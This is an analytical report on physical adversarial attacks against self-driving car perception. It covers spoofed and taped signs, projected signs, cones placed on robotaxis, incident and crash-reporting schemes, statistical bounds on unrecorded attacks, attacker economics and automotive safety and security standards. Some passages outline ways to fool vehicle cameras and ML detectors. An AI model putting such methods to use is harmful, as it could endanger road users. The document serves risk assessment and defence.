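In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera*, researchers used a portable projector to display a traffic sign on a white screen, then drove a Renault Captur equipped with a Mobileye 630 PRO past it at about 25 km/h. They chose the screen for convenience, but a clean white surface probably shows a sign more clearly than most roadside surfaces.

Some tests combine deliberate changes with natural conditions. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) summarises a comparison by Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, of a Tesla using Autopilot and a Lexus with lidar. The Tesla failed to detect obstacles in fog and heavy rain, which a driver could meet on any road, and also failed to detect a painted wall put up deliberately.

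Most research on attacks does not test them in ordinary traffic. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, concludes that nobody has yet evaluated such attacks comprehensively in changing real-world conditions.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that they could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group Safe Street Rebel demonstrated the method in a TikTok video and used it on cars run by Waymo and Cruise. *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them* (Curry, 2023) reports that the activists, who campaign for walking, cycling and public transport, called the protest the "Week of Cone". They wanted to influence an upcoming vote on whether to expand the services.

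The cars probably read the cones correctly. A Mission Local reporter who went out with the group writes that the cars treat cones as a sign of an emergency. If so, the activists had learned to exploit a cautious rule. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, found similar behavior in open-source driving software, which could stop or swerve abruptly because of ordinary objects on the road. He told Northern California Public Media that developers make the software very cautious because a safety violation would be so serious. He had not studied Waymo's or Cruise's software.

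The protest doesn't count as an attack on perception, because the activists touched the cars and the software seems to have made no error about what was there. The cars stood still in the road for no good reason, much as a car would if it stopped for a false stop sign with no traffic behind it. Retraining the recognition software to resist adversarial patterns would not have prevented this.

The method was cheap but didn't scale well, because each cone stopped one car and an activist had to get close enough to place it. Mission Local's reporter watched the group wait with cones ready for a car that stayed too far away. An altered sign, by contrast, keeps working after whoever altered it has left.

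The activists who put cones on driverless cars wanted attention rather than a crash, so a sticker that people can't see would have been of little use to them. One organiser told NPR, in a story published by KQED, that the group thought the cones would make a funny image that could captivate people. The group accused the robotaxis of blocking buses and emergency vehicles, and had catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders. It spoke anonymously because it was unclear whether the protest was legal.

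Later acts were more violent. A crowd destroyed a Waymo car in San Francisco in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and vandals damaged Waymo cars in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. Fortune (2025) also mentions people who slashed tyres or threw fireworks into self-driving vehicles, and a man with a hatchet who chased several Cruise taxis, some with passengers inside. All these people attacked the vehicles directly, and none altered a sign, a light or a lane marking to mislead them.

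### What the AI Incident Database would include

The editors of the AI Incident Database group reports about the same event under one incident number. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm. They advise editors to exclude security demonstrations that cause no harm or near harm. A car crash caused by a sign that someone had altered would normally qualify as an incident.

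The AI Incident Database includes both well-known demonstrations, but not as ordinary incidents. *Incident 159* covers Keen Security Lab's tests. The editors later downgraded it to an "issue", their term for a potential harm that hasn't yet occurred. An automatic classifier filed it under lack of capability or robustness rather than malicious actors, and labelled the intent "Other". The database also includes MIT Technology Review's article on McAfee's test, as a report whose page shows no incident number.

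An incident entry names the developer of the AI system, its deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. It also has a title, a date, a description and an optional editor's note. The guide lists attackers among the possible deployers, but a person who puts tape on a sign neither operates the car nor chooses to use its software. An editor would probably have to mention that person in the description, which is usually about 500 characters long.

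Editors also ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. This test could separate subtle attacks from crude interference. If a driverless car runs through a junction where someone has removed the stop sign, an editor might decide that a human driver would have done the same and leave the case out. The case is much more likely to qualify if the sign has a sticker that only the software misreads.

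Failed attacks are less likely to appear in the database. Under the guide's rules, an event usually counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A driver on the crossing road who brakes in time would count, but a built-in safeguard that works as designed usually would not. If an attack hides a stop sign from a car's camera but the car stops anyway because the sign is on its map, the database probably won't include the incident.

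Annotators from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classify some of the incidents in more detail. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists the fields they fill in, which include the number of people injured, the data the system used, and whether the event was a test or demonstration. One field records whether anyone intentionally developed or deployed the AI to cause harm. That would miss a vandal who causes an ordinary car's software to harm its owner. An altered sign fits best in the field for "abnormal or atypical operational conditions", which annotators most often leave blank.

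The database also depends on what the press covers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the database's 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025 with collisions reported to California's DMV. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in the state must report a collision within ten days. The correlation between the two counts over time was only 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. A year with few database entries could still have had many collisions.

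News reports can make demonstrations look like malicious attacks, too. CBS News and MIT Technology Review both wrote that hackers had tricked a Tesla into the wrong lane "in traffic" in 2019. They appear to mean a test that Keen Security Lab researchers staged with their own car. Both also say that stop sign stickers made by Eykholt's team fooled a self-driving car, when the stickers had fooled a classifier. Anyone who counts attacks from news reports has to trace each story back to the original test.

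The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a similar monitor that includes some demonstrations, such as Rober's. Searching its headlines for vandalism can miss relevant entries. OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Disrupts Kamala Harris Motorcade* (2024) summarises how a stalled car blocked the then vice president's motorcade, but its explanation of why this counts as an incident lists vandalism and emotional trauma, which have no obvious connection with the summary. The monitor may have merged two stories.

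### What crash reports would show

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or supervised driver assistance, whether or not the press covers them. It took effect on 16 June 2025.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires fewer reports than earlier versions did. According to a 2026 notice in the Federal Register, less severe crashes of automated vehicles now have to be reported only if property damage exceeds a threshold, and NHTSA removed fields from the form that it did not consider critical to safety. Consumer Reports points out a larger change for supervised cars, whose makers no longer have to report a crash just because the car was towed. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, if the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable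 road user, or if an airbag deployed. If a misreading like McAfee's made a car speed up and hit a barrier at low speed, the manufacturer might not have to report the crash, even if the car needed towing.

The most obvious place for an altered sign is the narrative, the written account of what happened. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's guide to an earlier version of the order, explains that companies could claim confidentiality for exactly three things:

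- the version of the driving system
- whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for
- the narrative

An outsider would also need these details, among others, to recognise an attack. The narrative might mention tape on a sign, and the version might show that several cars that crashed at one junction ran the same software.

Comparisons over time are also difficult. NHTSA says that companies sometimes reported supervised systems as automated ones, or the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct this. The agency also warns on its data page that the newer files follow the fields of the third amendment, while the older ones are in an archive.

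| Scheme | What it collects | Where an altered sign could appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm or near harm | Description or editor's note |
| CSET's additional fields | Details of incidents in that database | Abnormal operating conditions, usually blank |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards, including some demonstrations | AI-generated summary |
| NHTSA crash reports | Crashes that meet the reporting thresholds | Narrative, which companies could keep confidential under the earlier order |

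Each scheme depends on somebody noticing the alteration and thinking it worth mentioning. A bag over a stop sign is easy to see if it is still there when the police arrive. A small piece of tape may go unnoticed, and a projected sign leaves nothing to find. The company might then report only that its car failed to stop, as it would after a natural misreading.

NHTSA's order doesn't cover attacks that cause no crash. If a false stop sign left a robotaxi standing in the road, the incident could fit the California regulator's definition of a stoppage event, like the stoppages during the San Francisco power cut. A count of such events wouldn't show whether a person, a power failure or the car's own software had caused them.

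## What the scarcity of documented attacks shows

If people often attacked vehicle perception on public roads, somebody should have recorded a case by now, but nobody seems to have done so. Perhaps few people want to attack, attacks rarely work, people who want to cause trouble have easier ways to do it, or attacks happen without anyone noticing. If the risk is low because few people are interested, it could rise quickly if more become interested, whereas unnoticed attacks would mean the risk is already present.

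All four explanations affect how many cases a search can expect to find:

expected recorded attacks = people who want to make a vehicle fail × share who tamper with what it sees × share of those who succeed × share of successes that someone records

If 1,000 people want to make a vehicle fail and each of the three shares is 10%, the expected number of recorded attacks is one, and there is a 37% chance of finding none. Finding no recorded attacks therefore limits only the product of the four factors. We need other evidence about each factor to tell the explanations apart.

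### What an empty record rules out

Let r be the probability that a successful attack occurs in one sign encounter. If encounters are independent and somebody records every attack, the probability of n encounters without a recorded attack is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the same 3/n limit that applied to harmless misreadings:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

At any higher rate, there would have been more than a 95% chance of at least one recorded attack. If people recognise and record only a share q of attacks, recorded attacks occur at the rate qr, and the upper bound on the true rate becomes

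r < 3/(qn)

For 1,000 million encounters, the bound is three successful attacks if q is 100% and 30 if q is 10%.

Encounters with the same altered sign aren't independent, though, because a sticker that fools one car will probably fool the next car of that model. It is therefore safer to count altered signs than encounters. With no documented attacks, the upper bound on the expected number of altered signs that fooled at least one car is 3/q, however many encounters there were. If q is 10%, the bound is 30 signs, which would have caused 3,000 misreadings if each fooled 100 cars.

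How much an empty record should change someone's mind depends on q, the probability that a successful attack is recorded. If five successful attacks were expected in some period and they occurred independently, the number recorded would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5q, and the probability of recording none would be e^(−5q).

| Share of attacks that someone would record (q) | Chance of recording none if five were expected | 95% upper bound on expected attacks |
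|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 10% | 61% | 30 |
| 50% | 8.2% | 6 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 3.3 |

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the expected number of attacks was 5 or 0.05. If each attack had a 90% chance of being documented, finding no documented attacks lowers the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 1%. If each attack had a 10% chance of being documented, the probability falls only to 38%.

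People who disagree about the risk can also draw different conclusions from the same record. Someone who is certain that five attacks were expected, but unsure whether q is 10% or 90%, should become 98% confident that q is 10%, and will read the empty record as evidence that attacks go unnoticed. Someone who is confident that q is high will read it as evidence that attacks are rare. Settling the matter would require measuring q separately, for example by having testers alter signs on a closed road and checking how often investigators who don't know about the test find the cause.

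### Why an attack may go unrecorded

Evidence of an altered sign can disappear before an investigator arrives. The attacker can remove a sticker after an hour, and a road crew may replace a damaged sign.

If a driver was supervising the car, the police and insurers have an obvious person to blame. The driver may not know that the software misread anything. Officials who hold the driver fully responsible, as the Flemish transport ministry did after the Brussels test, have little reason to inspect the sign.

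An engineer who finds a misreading will usually assume it had a natural cause. In the invented fleet example, natural misreadings outnumbered those caused by attacks by 100,000 to 1. If the engineer finds a trace of glue on the sign, and such traces are 1,000 times as common on attacked signs as on naturally misread ones, the odds are still 100 to 1 that the cause was natural. Frequent natural misreadings therefore make attacks harder to recognise, as well as a smaller share of all errors.

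These obstacles combine. If an investigator reaches the sign in time in half of cases, looks beyond the driver in half of those, and suspects tampering in 40% of the cases that remain, q is 10%. These numbers are invented, but they could occur without anyone being especially careless.

Attacks that fool many cars are more likely to be discovered. If each misreading has an independent 1% chance of leading someone to discover the alteration, an attack that fools 100 cars has a 63% chance of being discovered. The absence of documented attacks is therefore better evidence against large or long-lasting attacks than against brief ones. It is also fairly good evidence against attacks by people who want publicity, since they would probably announce what they had done.

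*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) recommends checking a random sample of a system's predictions by hand to limit how many attacks can go unnoticed. A few hundred checks would be enough for a business that suspects 1% of its inputs are attacks. In the invented fleet, one encounter in a million involves an altered sign, so by the 3/n rule an operator would need about three million checks without finding an altered sign to show that the rate is probably no higher than that. Checking only the places where the camera disagrees with the map would take far less work, but it would miss signs that aren't on the map.

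### How far low success explains the record

There is good evidence that many attacks fail outside the laboratory. In the rooftop tests, only two of 30 combinations of attack and car function worked. *FRAME* (2025), which proposes a method for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, finds that physical attacks in its dataset succeed less often than digital ones in every field it covers. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a system succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with complete knowledge.

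Some methods work on production cars. McAfee's single piece of tape worked in 58% of tests on one car, and DiffSign's false signs worked in 97%. A bag over a stop sign hides it from every camera. Although low success rates can explain why nobody has recorded a malicious use of the more delicate stickers, they can't explain why nobody has recorded someone bagging a sign to trick a driverless car.

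People may have carried out crude attacks on vehicle perception, such as removing stop signs, that the police recorded as ordinary vandalism. Police can't tell from a missing stop sign alone whether the person who took it wanted to mislead automated vehicles, mislead human drivers or keep the sign as decoration. The physical evidence of a crude attack is easy to notice, but the attacker's intention is the detail most likely to go unrecorded.

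### Attacks have to pay on average

Researchers who study internet crime have faced a similar puzzle. Most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet few seem to be harmed in any year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains that an attack that can succeed may still not be worth attempting on a large scale. Someone who knows your dog's name may be able to guess your bank password, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts it opened would yield.

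Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, develops the argument. Security engineers often assume that an attacker will try every available method until one works. With two billion internet users and, say, two million attackers, each attacker would have a thousand users to persist with, so this can't be true for everyone. An attacker who wants money instead has to satisfy

E[G] − C > 0

where E[G] is the average gain per attack, including the attacks that fail, and C is the cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, which can be the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers made with a stolen password, for example, so thieves need accomplices who will pass the money on in a form that nobody can reverse.

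Costs also grow in different ways as the number of victims N increases. In a scalable attack, such as a mass email, doubling the number of victims adds very little:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

In a non-scalable attack, each victim takes separate effort, so the cost is proportional to the number of victims. Herley includes any attack that requires physical proximity, because getting close to a million people costs much more than getting close to one. His earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that an attacker who works on victims one at a time has to find people with far more than average to lose. Such an attacker never targets most people, because attacking them would reduce the attacker's average profit.

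Profitable victims are hard to find when they are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. In the published version of the article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley applies this to someone who spies on screens and keyboards at close range. He guesses that one device in 100,000 would be worth the effort, which raises the required factor to 5,000. He concludes that most assets, even weakly defended ones, escape attack because nobody targets them.

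### The costs and gains of altering a sign

An attack on a road sign is partly scalable, since a thousand cars can pass one altered sign without further work by the attacker. But each new place requires another visit, with another chance of being seen. Making more cars miss a stop sign also increases the danger without earning the attacker any money, whereas a spammer can expect more sales from reaching more people.

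Insurance fraud is one of the few ways to profit from such an attack. Suppose a fraudster hopes to claim £10,000 after a crash, an altered sign fools the chosen car one time in ten, and one misreading in ten leads to a suitable crash. The average gain is £100 per attempt, which has to cover the preparation, the trip and the risk of injury or prison. Braking sharply in front of another car would produce a crash more reliably and require no knowledge of its software.

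The fixed cost of developing a new method also discourages attackers. Allodi and Massacci model criminals who attack large numbers of computers and must pay this cost before using each method. The model predicts that they will usually exploit only one weakness in each version of a program, prefer weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and take their time before developing a new method. Data on attacks against real systems fit these predictions. If the same holds on the road, a long gap between the first demonstrations and the first malicious use would be normal, and the scarcity of documented attacks since the sticker experiments of 2017 would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. People who already have a method that works, such as putting a cone on a robotaxi, also have little reason to develop another.

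### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money and leaves open which targets are most at risk from other attackers. He mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and wiping his devices. Honan lost much of his digital life but no money, and Herley doubts that anyone could have made much from the attack, so it doesn't fit the profit rule.

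For such people, the rule needs another term for whatever else they value:

E[G] + B − C > 0

Here B is the value to the attacker of amusement, revenge, publicity or political effect. A bored teenager with a roll of tape may have a small B, but C is small too, so the economic argument gives little reason to expect such vandalism to be rare. People already deface signs for fun. It matters more whether fooling a car would be more fun than the alternatives, given that the vandal may not be there when a car goes wrong.

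Protesters have stronger motives, but a subtle sticker wouldn't attract the attention that the San Francisco activists wanted. For an extortionist, a company that runs thousands of robotaxis is rich and conspicuous enough to be worth targeting individually, and the attacker would need only one payment. But the extortionist would probably have to show that the method works to be believed, then collect the money without being caught. If the company paid and kept quiet, the attack wouldn't appear in the public record.

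The record is least informative about states. A government might study how to disrupt another country's traffic and save the method for a conflict. Every day before the conflict would then pass without an attack, but those days would not be independent trials, as the 3/n rule requires. The low upper bound that the rule would give after a thousand such days would be no guide to the risk on the first day of a war.

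### Where people do evade machine learning

Evading email filters and antivirus programs is profitable, so attackers put effort into it. Gilmer and colleagues describe spammers who put their advertisements into specially made images to get past filters that read text. Writers of sophisticated malware encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it, so that each copy looks different. These attackers have money at stake every day and can make many attempts cheaply from a distance. Some can also test their work on a copy of the defence before using it. A roadside attacker lacks these advantages, except that they could perhaps test an attack on a rented car.

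Even in these fields, attackers seem to prefer simple methods. Much research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, uses the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real cases of this. They found none in the AI Incident Database, so they asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep learning system that looks for fake login pages and similar frauds.

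In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and left them for people to check. Most looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers then examined a small group of the others for deliberate evasion. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which draws on the same work, reports that two researchers tried to infer the attackers' tactics in 100 pages that the detector handled poorly. The tactics they inferred included decades-old tricks that still worked, such as cropping (20 pages), leaving out the visual logo (13) and adding a background pattern (8).

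Phishing helps separate the explanations because it has plenty of motivated attackers. A lack of interest therefore can't explain why the researchers found no sign of gradient-based attacks, and the likely reason is that attackers have easier methods. On the road, both explanations may apply. If malicious attacks do begin there, the first ones are likely to use a bag, some tape or a printed false sign. The phishing data also resemble Thatcham's road tests, because Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers hadn't predicted, even though criminals made every page in the sample.

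A finished phishing page doesn't show how its author designed it, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* points out that only the attacker could confirm the tactic. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may use gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for research on how to recognise such attacks afterwards. The same limits apply to attacks on road signs, and investigators there may not even have the altered object to examine, as phishing investigators do, because the sign may already be back to normal.

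An attacker who doesn't use gradients may still search methodically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best result and tries again. The roadside equivalent would be moving a piece of tape around a sign until a rented car misreads it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers systems that detect intruders on computer networks, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients or easily send it test queries. It says the most practical attacks on these systems are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

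Attackers also have to defeat the whole system around a model. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, which mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attempts to send many test messages, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. Spammers may not learn quickly whether a message got through, or even that a model classified it. A car that checks its camera against a map, tracks each sign over time and brakes for crossing traffic presents a similar difficulty. Someone who watches it stop can't tell which part of the system caused it to stop.

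Time can matter more to an attacker than technical efficiency. In a 2021 contest, teams altered phishing pages to get past a detector, using as few test queries as possible. The winner needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might prefer the faster method, and time would matter even more on a road, where each test means another drive past the sign. Researchers rarely report the time or money an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three of them gave a monetary cost.

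Raff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases. They looked for malicious attacks outside universities, mostly in the case studies of MITRE ATLAS, and found that many supposedly real examples were research or came from people who had reported a weakness to the company. None of the eight cases they discuss in detail involves a vehicle. In one, researchers got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance by adding pieces of text from its list of trusted programs. But malware authors can also get past antivirus programs without studying the detector, by using standard tools that disguise a program's contents. The review dates from 2023 and left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, so it adds only a little evidence that nobody has attacked vehicles.

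### Why the past rate may not last

An upper bound on past attacks predicts future ones only if conditions stay the same, and driverless fleets are growing. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the San Francisco power cut and recalled nearly 4,000 in June 2026. If fleets grow tenfold and attacks per car remain constant, an upper bound of 30 attacks in a given period becomes 300. The rate per car could also rise, because a protester or an extortionist has more to gain from attacking a driverless car than from making a dashboard show the wrong speed limit.

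Growth should also make attacks easier to recognise. When a driverless car runs a stop sign, there is no driver to blame, and the company has a strong interest in finding the cause. An increase in recorded cases could therefore come partly from better recognition (a higher q).

The cost of an attack could fall suddenly. lucavauda's blog post *Failure got cheap* summarises a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues on how language models might change computer crime. In the paper's simplified model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it. If that cost collapses, attackers can profit from attacking rarely used programs that were not worth attacking before.

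Roadside attacks would benefit less, because someone still has to put up the sticker. Suppose a pattern costs £1,000 to design and each sign costs £50 to alter. If the design becomes free, the total cost of altering one sign falls by 95%, from £1,050 to £50. Altering 50 signs still costs £2,500, down from £3,500. Cheap design therefore helps a lone vandal altering one sign most, though the vandal could already cover the sign with a bag. Attacks might also become cheaper if cars obey written commands, since anyone can print the word "Proceed".

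An empty record also doesn't show how many people would attack if attacks were cheaper. Suppose 10,000 people would enjoy fooling a car, but none would spend more than £200 on it. If an attack cost £1,000, there would be none, however long anyone watched, but if the cost fell to £50, there could be hundreds or thousands.

One successful attack could have the same effect, because others could copy it without having to develop their own. Manufacturers would also learn of the attack from the publicity, but not all of them can correct their cars quickly.

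### Claims that quiet years can't refute

The lack of recorded attacks frustrates both sides because some security claims can't be disproved. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the fact that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, since an attack may still come however long nothing has happened.

No observation can refute the claim that a given protection is necessary. To refute it, someone would have to find a system that is secure without the protection, and nobody can establish that a system will stay secure forever. Herley says he used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't disprove the claim that such passwords are unsafe, because someone could break into the account tomorrow. One successful attack, however, refutes the claim that a protection is sufficient.

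The same applies to the claim that driverless cars need sign recognition that resists adversarial stickers. If cars without this protection drive safely for ten years, a supporter can say that no sufficiently motivated attacker has come along yet. Comparing a fleet that has the protection with one that doesn't wouldn't settle the matter either. If one unprotected car in a million each year meets an attack that the protection would have stopped, an unprotected fleet of 4,000 cars would see one such attack every 250 years on average, so both fleets would almost certainly have the same results. Herley gives other reasons why equal results don't prove a measure useless. For example, passengers on a ship without lifeboats have the same experience as those on a ship with them, unless the ship sinks.

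Herley worries that each new demonstration then justifies adding a defence, but years without documented attacks never justify removing one. In his extreme example, a person with 100 accounts who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each would have to remember the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. In a car, an unnecessary defence could make the system worse at reading ordinary signs in fog.

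More specific claims avoid the problem. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that claims about security should develop as people find counterexamples, much as scientific theories do. An engineer could claim that a car with a certain defence will cross the stop line less often than one without it when both approach the same altered sign at 35 mph. A few days of track testing could refute that. Someone who expects malicious attacks could predict how many will occur by the end of 2030 and how many of those investigators will recognise. If none were documented by then, that would count against the forecast.

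A defender can also calculate how common attacks would have to be to justify a defence, as Goodfellow did, without claiming that it is necessary. Raff and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to attacks that do more harm than natural errors. Their hardened model is less accurate on ordinary inputs but has no special weakness to attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model. If a is the ordinary model's accuracy, r the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and k the cost of an error caused by an attack relative to a natural one, the largest loss of accuracy z worth accepting is

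z = r × k × a / (1 − r + r × k)

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, attackers alter 1% of inputs and all errors are equally harmful, the hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to do no more harm than the ordinary one. In the invented fleet, attackers have altered only one sign encounter in a million. But if a successful attack is 100,000 times as harmful as an average misreading, as it was with g at 10%, the hardened model can be up to 8.6 percentage points less accurate. That margin falls to about 0.9 points if attacks fool the ordinary model only a tenth of the time and don't raise the hardened model's usual error rate.

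## How safety and security rules divide the two risks

A car maker can use Raff and colleagues' formula only if it knows what share of signs attackers have altered. Nobody has that figure, and the engineering standards for cars don't require it. Engineers use the safety standard to judge how likely an ordinary misreading is to do harm, and the security standard to judge how much effort an attack would take. The two assessments can lead to different work on the same neural network.

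### Hazards in a system that works as designed

An older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics, such as a failed chip or a programming error. But a camera system can misread a worn sign even when every part works as intended. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers hazards like this, which arise because a specification is incomplete or the technology has limits. Standards from ISO, the international standards body, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

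ISO (2022) gives two examples with road signs. In one, the specification omits an uncommon sign, so the car can't process it. In the other, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors, then improve the system, restrict where it may operate or hand control to the driver. They test the result in known scenarios and search for dangerous ones they haven't thought of.

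ISO 21448 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much like the natural half of the risk equation. Engineers can use traffic statistics to set an acceptable level, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres, and they also set a test target, such as a long drive without hazardous behaviour. By the 3/n rule, a car must drive about 30 million km without an accident to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one accident per 10 million km. This driving would reveal little about attacks unless people attacked the test cars as often as they will attack customers' cars.

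ISO 21448 covers hazards from weather and "passive infrastructure", which presumably includes road signs. It excludes cybersecurity threats, and its definition of misuse leaves out using the system with intent to cause harm. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities.

The standard that applies to a fallen stop sign can therefore depend on why it fell. If the wind blew it over, or a drunk person pushed it over for fun, ISO 21448 seems to apply. If someone pushed it over to make driverless cars crash, it looks like a security threat, although a car that doesn't detect a sign that no longer faces the road has no obvious security vulnerability. The car needs the same safe response in every case. ISO listed ISO 21448 as due for revision in June 2026, so this boundary may change.

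Some safety rules explicitly tolerate natural errors. The UN regulation on driver control assistance uses "the system shall" for firm requirements and "the system shall aim to" where outside disturbances may still change the result.

### Rating attacks by effort

The security standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, defines risk as a combination of impact and attack feasibility. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* explains that feasibility is high if an attack takes little effort and very low if it takes a great deal. One method the standard permits considers five factors, which *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis, lists as time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment.

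An analyst might fill them in like this for two ways of hiding a stop sign:

| Factor | Bag over the sign | Sticker designed for one car model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes | Days or weeks, including tests |
| Expertise | None | Machine learning |
| Knowledge of the system | None | How the detector works, or how it responds to test patterns |
| Window of opportunity | A few unobserved minutes at the sign | The same |
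| Equipment | A bag | A computer, a printer and a car for tests |

If the bag and the stickers both hide the sign from the car, the impact is the same, so the bag gets the higher risk rating. This agrees with Gilmer and colleagues' argument about the knocked-over sign. An engineer who follows the ratings would make sure the car can handle a missing sign before working on stickers.

Feasibility does not measure how often people will attack. According to the glossary entry, "attackers don't roll dice, they choose the path with the least effort". An attack that nobody has attempted can therefore be highly feasible. In the attacker's rule E[G] + B − C > 0, feasibility mainly describes the cost C. It leaves out what attackers gain and how many people would want to attack.

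### What the rules say about altered signs

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is binding where it is applied, which includes the European Union but not the United States. Before a new type of vehicle can go on sale, its maker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and protect the vehicle against the identified risks. The approval authority checks the documents and tests some of the protections, concentrating on risks rated high in the assessment.

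An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. None is an altered sign or lane marking. The closest entries are:

- false messages that appear to come from other vehicles or navigation satellites
- interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors
- manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet beside a gearbox sensor

The regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", which tape on a sign doesn't touch. But manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could well include a sticker designed to mislead a camera. The text leaves unclear whether an assessment that omits altered signs is complete.

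NHTSA's voluntary guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), is more specific. It recommends that manufacturers consider the risks of "road sign modification", blinded cameras and inputs that cause false detections by machine learning. It cites McAfee's altered speed limit sign and Keen Security Lab's work on the Tesla. NHTSA also wants vehicles to respond safely "even when an attack is successful".

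Manufacturers have a binding duty in Europe that doesn't mention altered signs, while the United States only advises them to consider such signs. The European test of speed limit systems excludes vandalised signs. None of these rules requires a manufacturer to test a car by driving it past an altered sign, unless the manufacturer's own security assessment leads the authority to ask for that test.

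Recent changes haven't filled this gap. A 2023 amendment improved the examples of spoofing, or faked input, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The examples in the text in force since January 2025 still concern electronic messages. None of the proposals that GlobalAutoRegs lists from March to May 2026 mentions altered signs or camera perception.

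In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed covering risks from companies that operate automated vehicles. These operators may be able to end automated driving remotely, so an attacker who controlled an operator's computers might stop many cars without altering any signs. In May, Germany asked on what legal basis manufacturers' duties can continue after they stop making a vehicle. The regulation now extends security monitoring until the last vehicle of a type leaves the road. This matters for older cars such as the 2016 Teslas in McAfee's test, although those cars predate the regulation.

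### One sticker under two methods

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) assessed five weaknesses of neural networks that process camera images, for both safety and security. They considered cars with Level 3 automation or above. The weaknesses were poor performance in unfamiliar conditions, heavy computing demands, decisions that engineers can't trace, impossible outputs such as floating pedestrians, and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

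For security they used the method in ISO/SAE 21434. One of their threats is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network of an approaching car see an empty road. The assessment goes as follows:

1. The system under assessment is the perception module, which turns camera images into a list of objects for the planning software.
2. The asset that needs protection is the accuracy of that list.
3. The threat is that the sticker removes a vehicle from the list, so the car doesn't brake for it.
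4. The impact is high because the car may crash.
5. The feasibility is medium because the attacker has to get physically close.
6. High impact and medium feasibility give a high risk.
7. The recommended treatment is to make the network more robust to physical changes, including by adversarial training.

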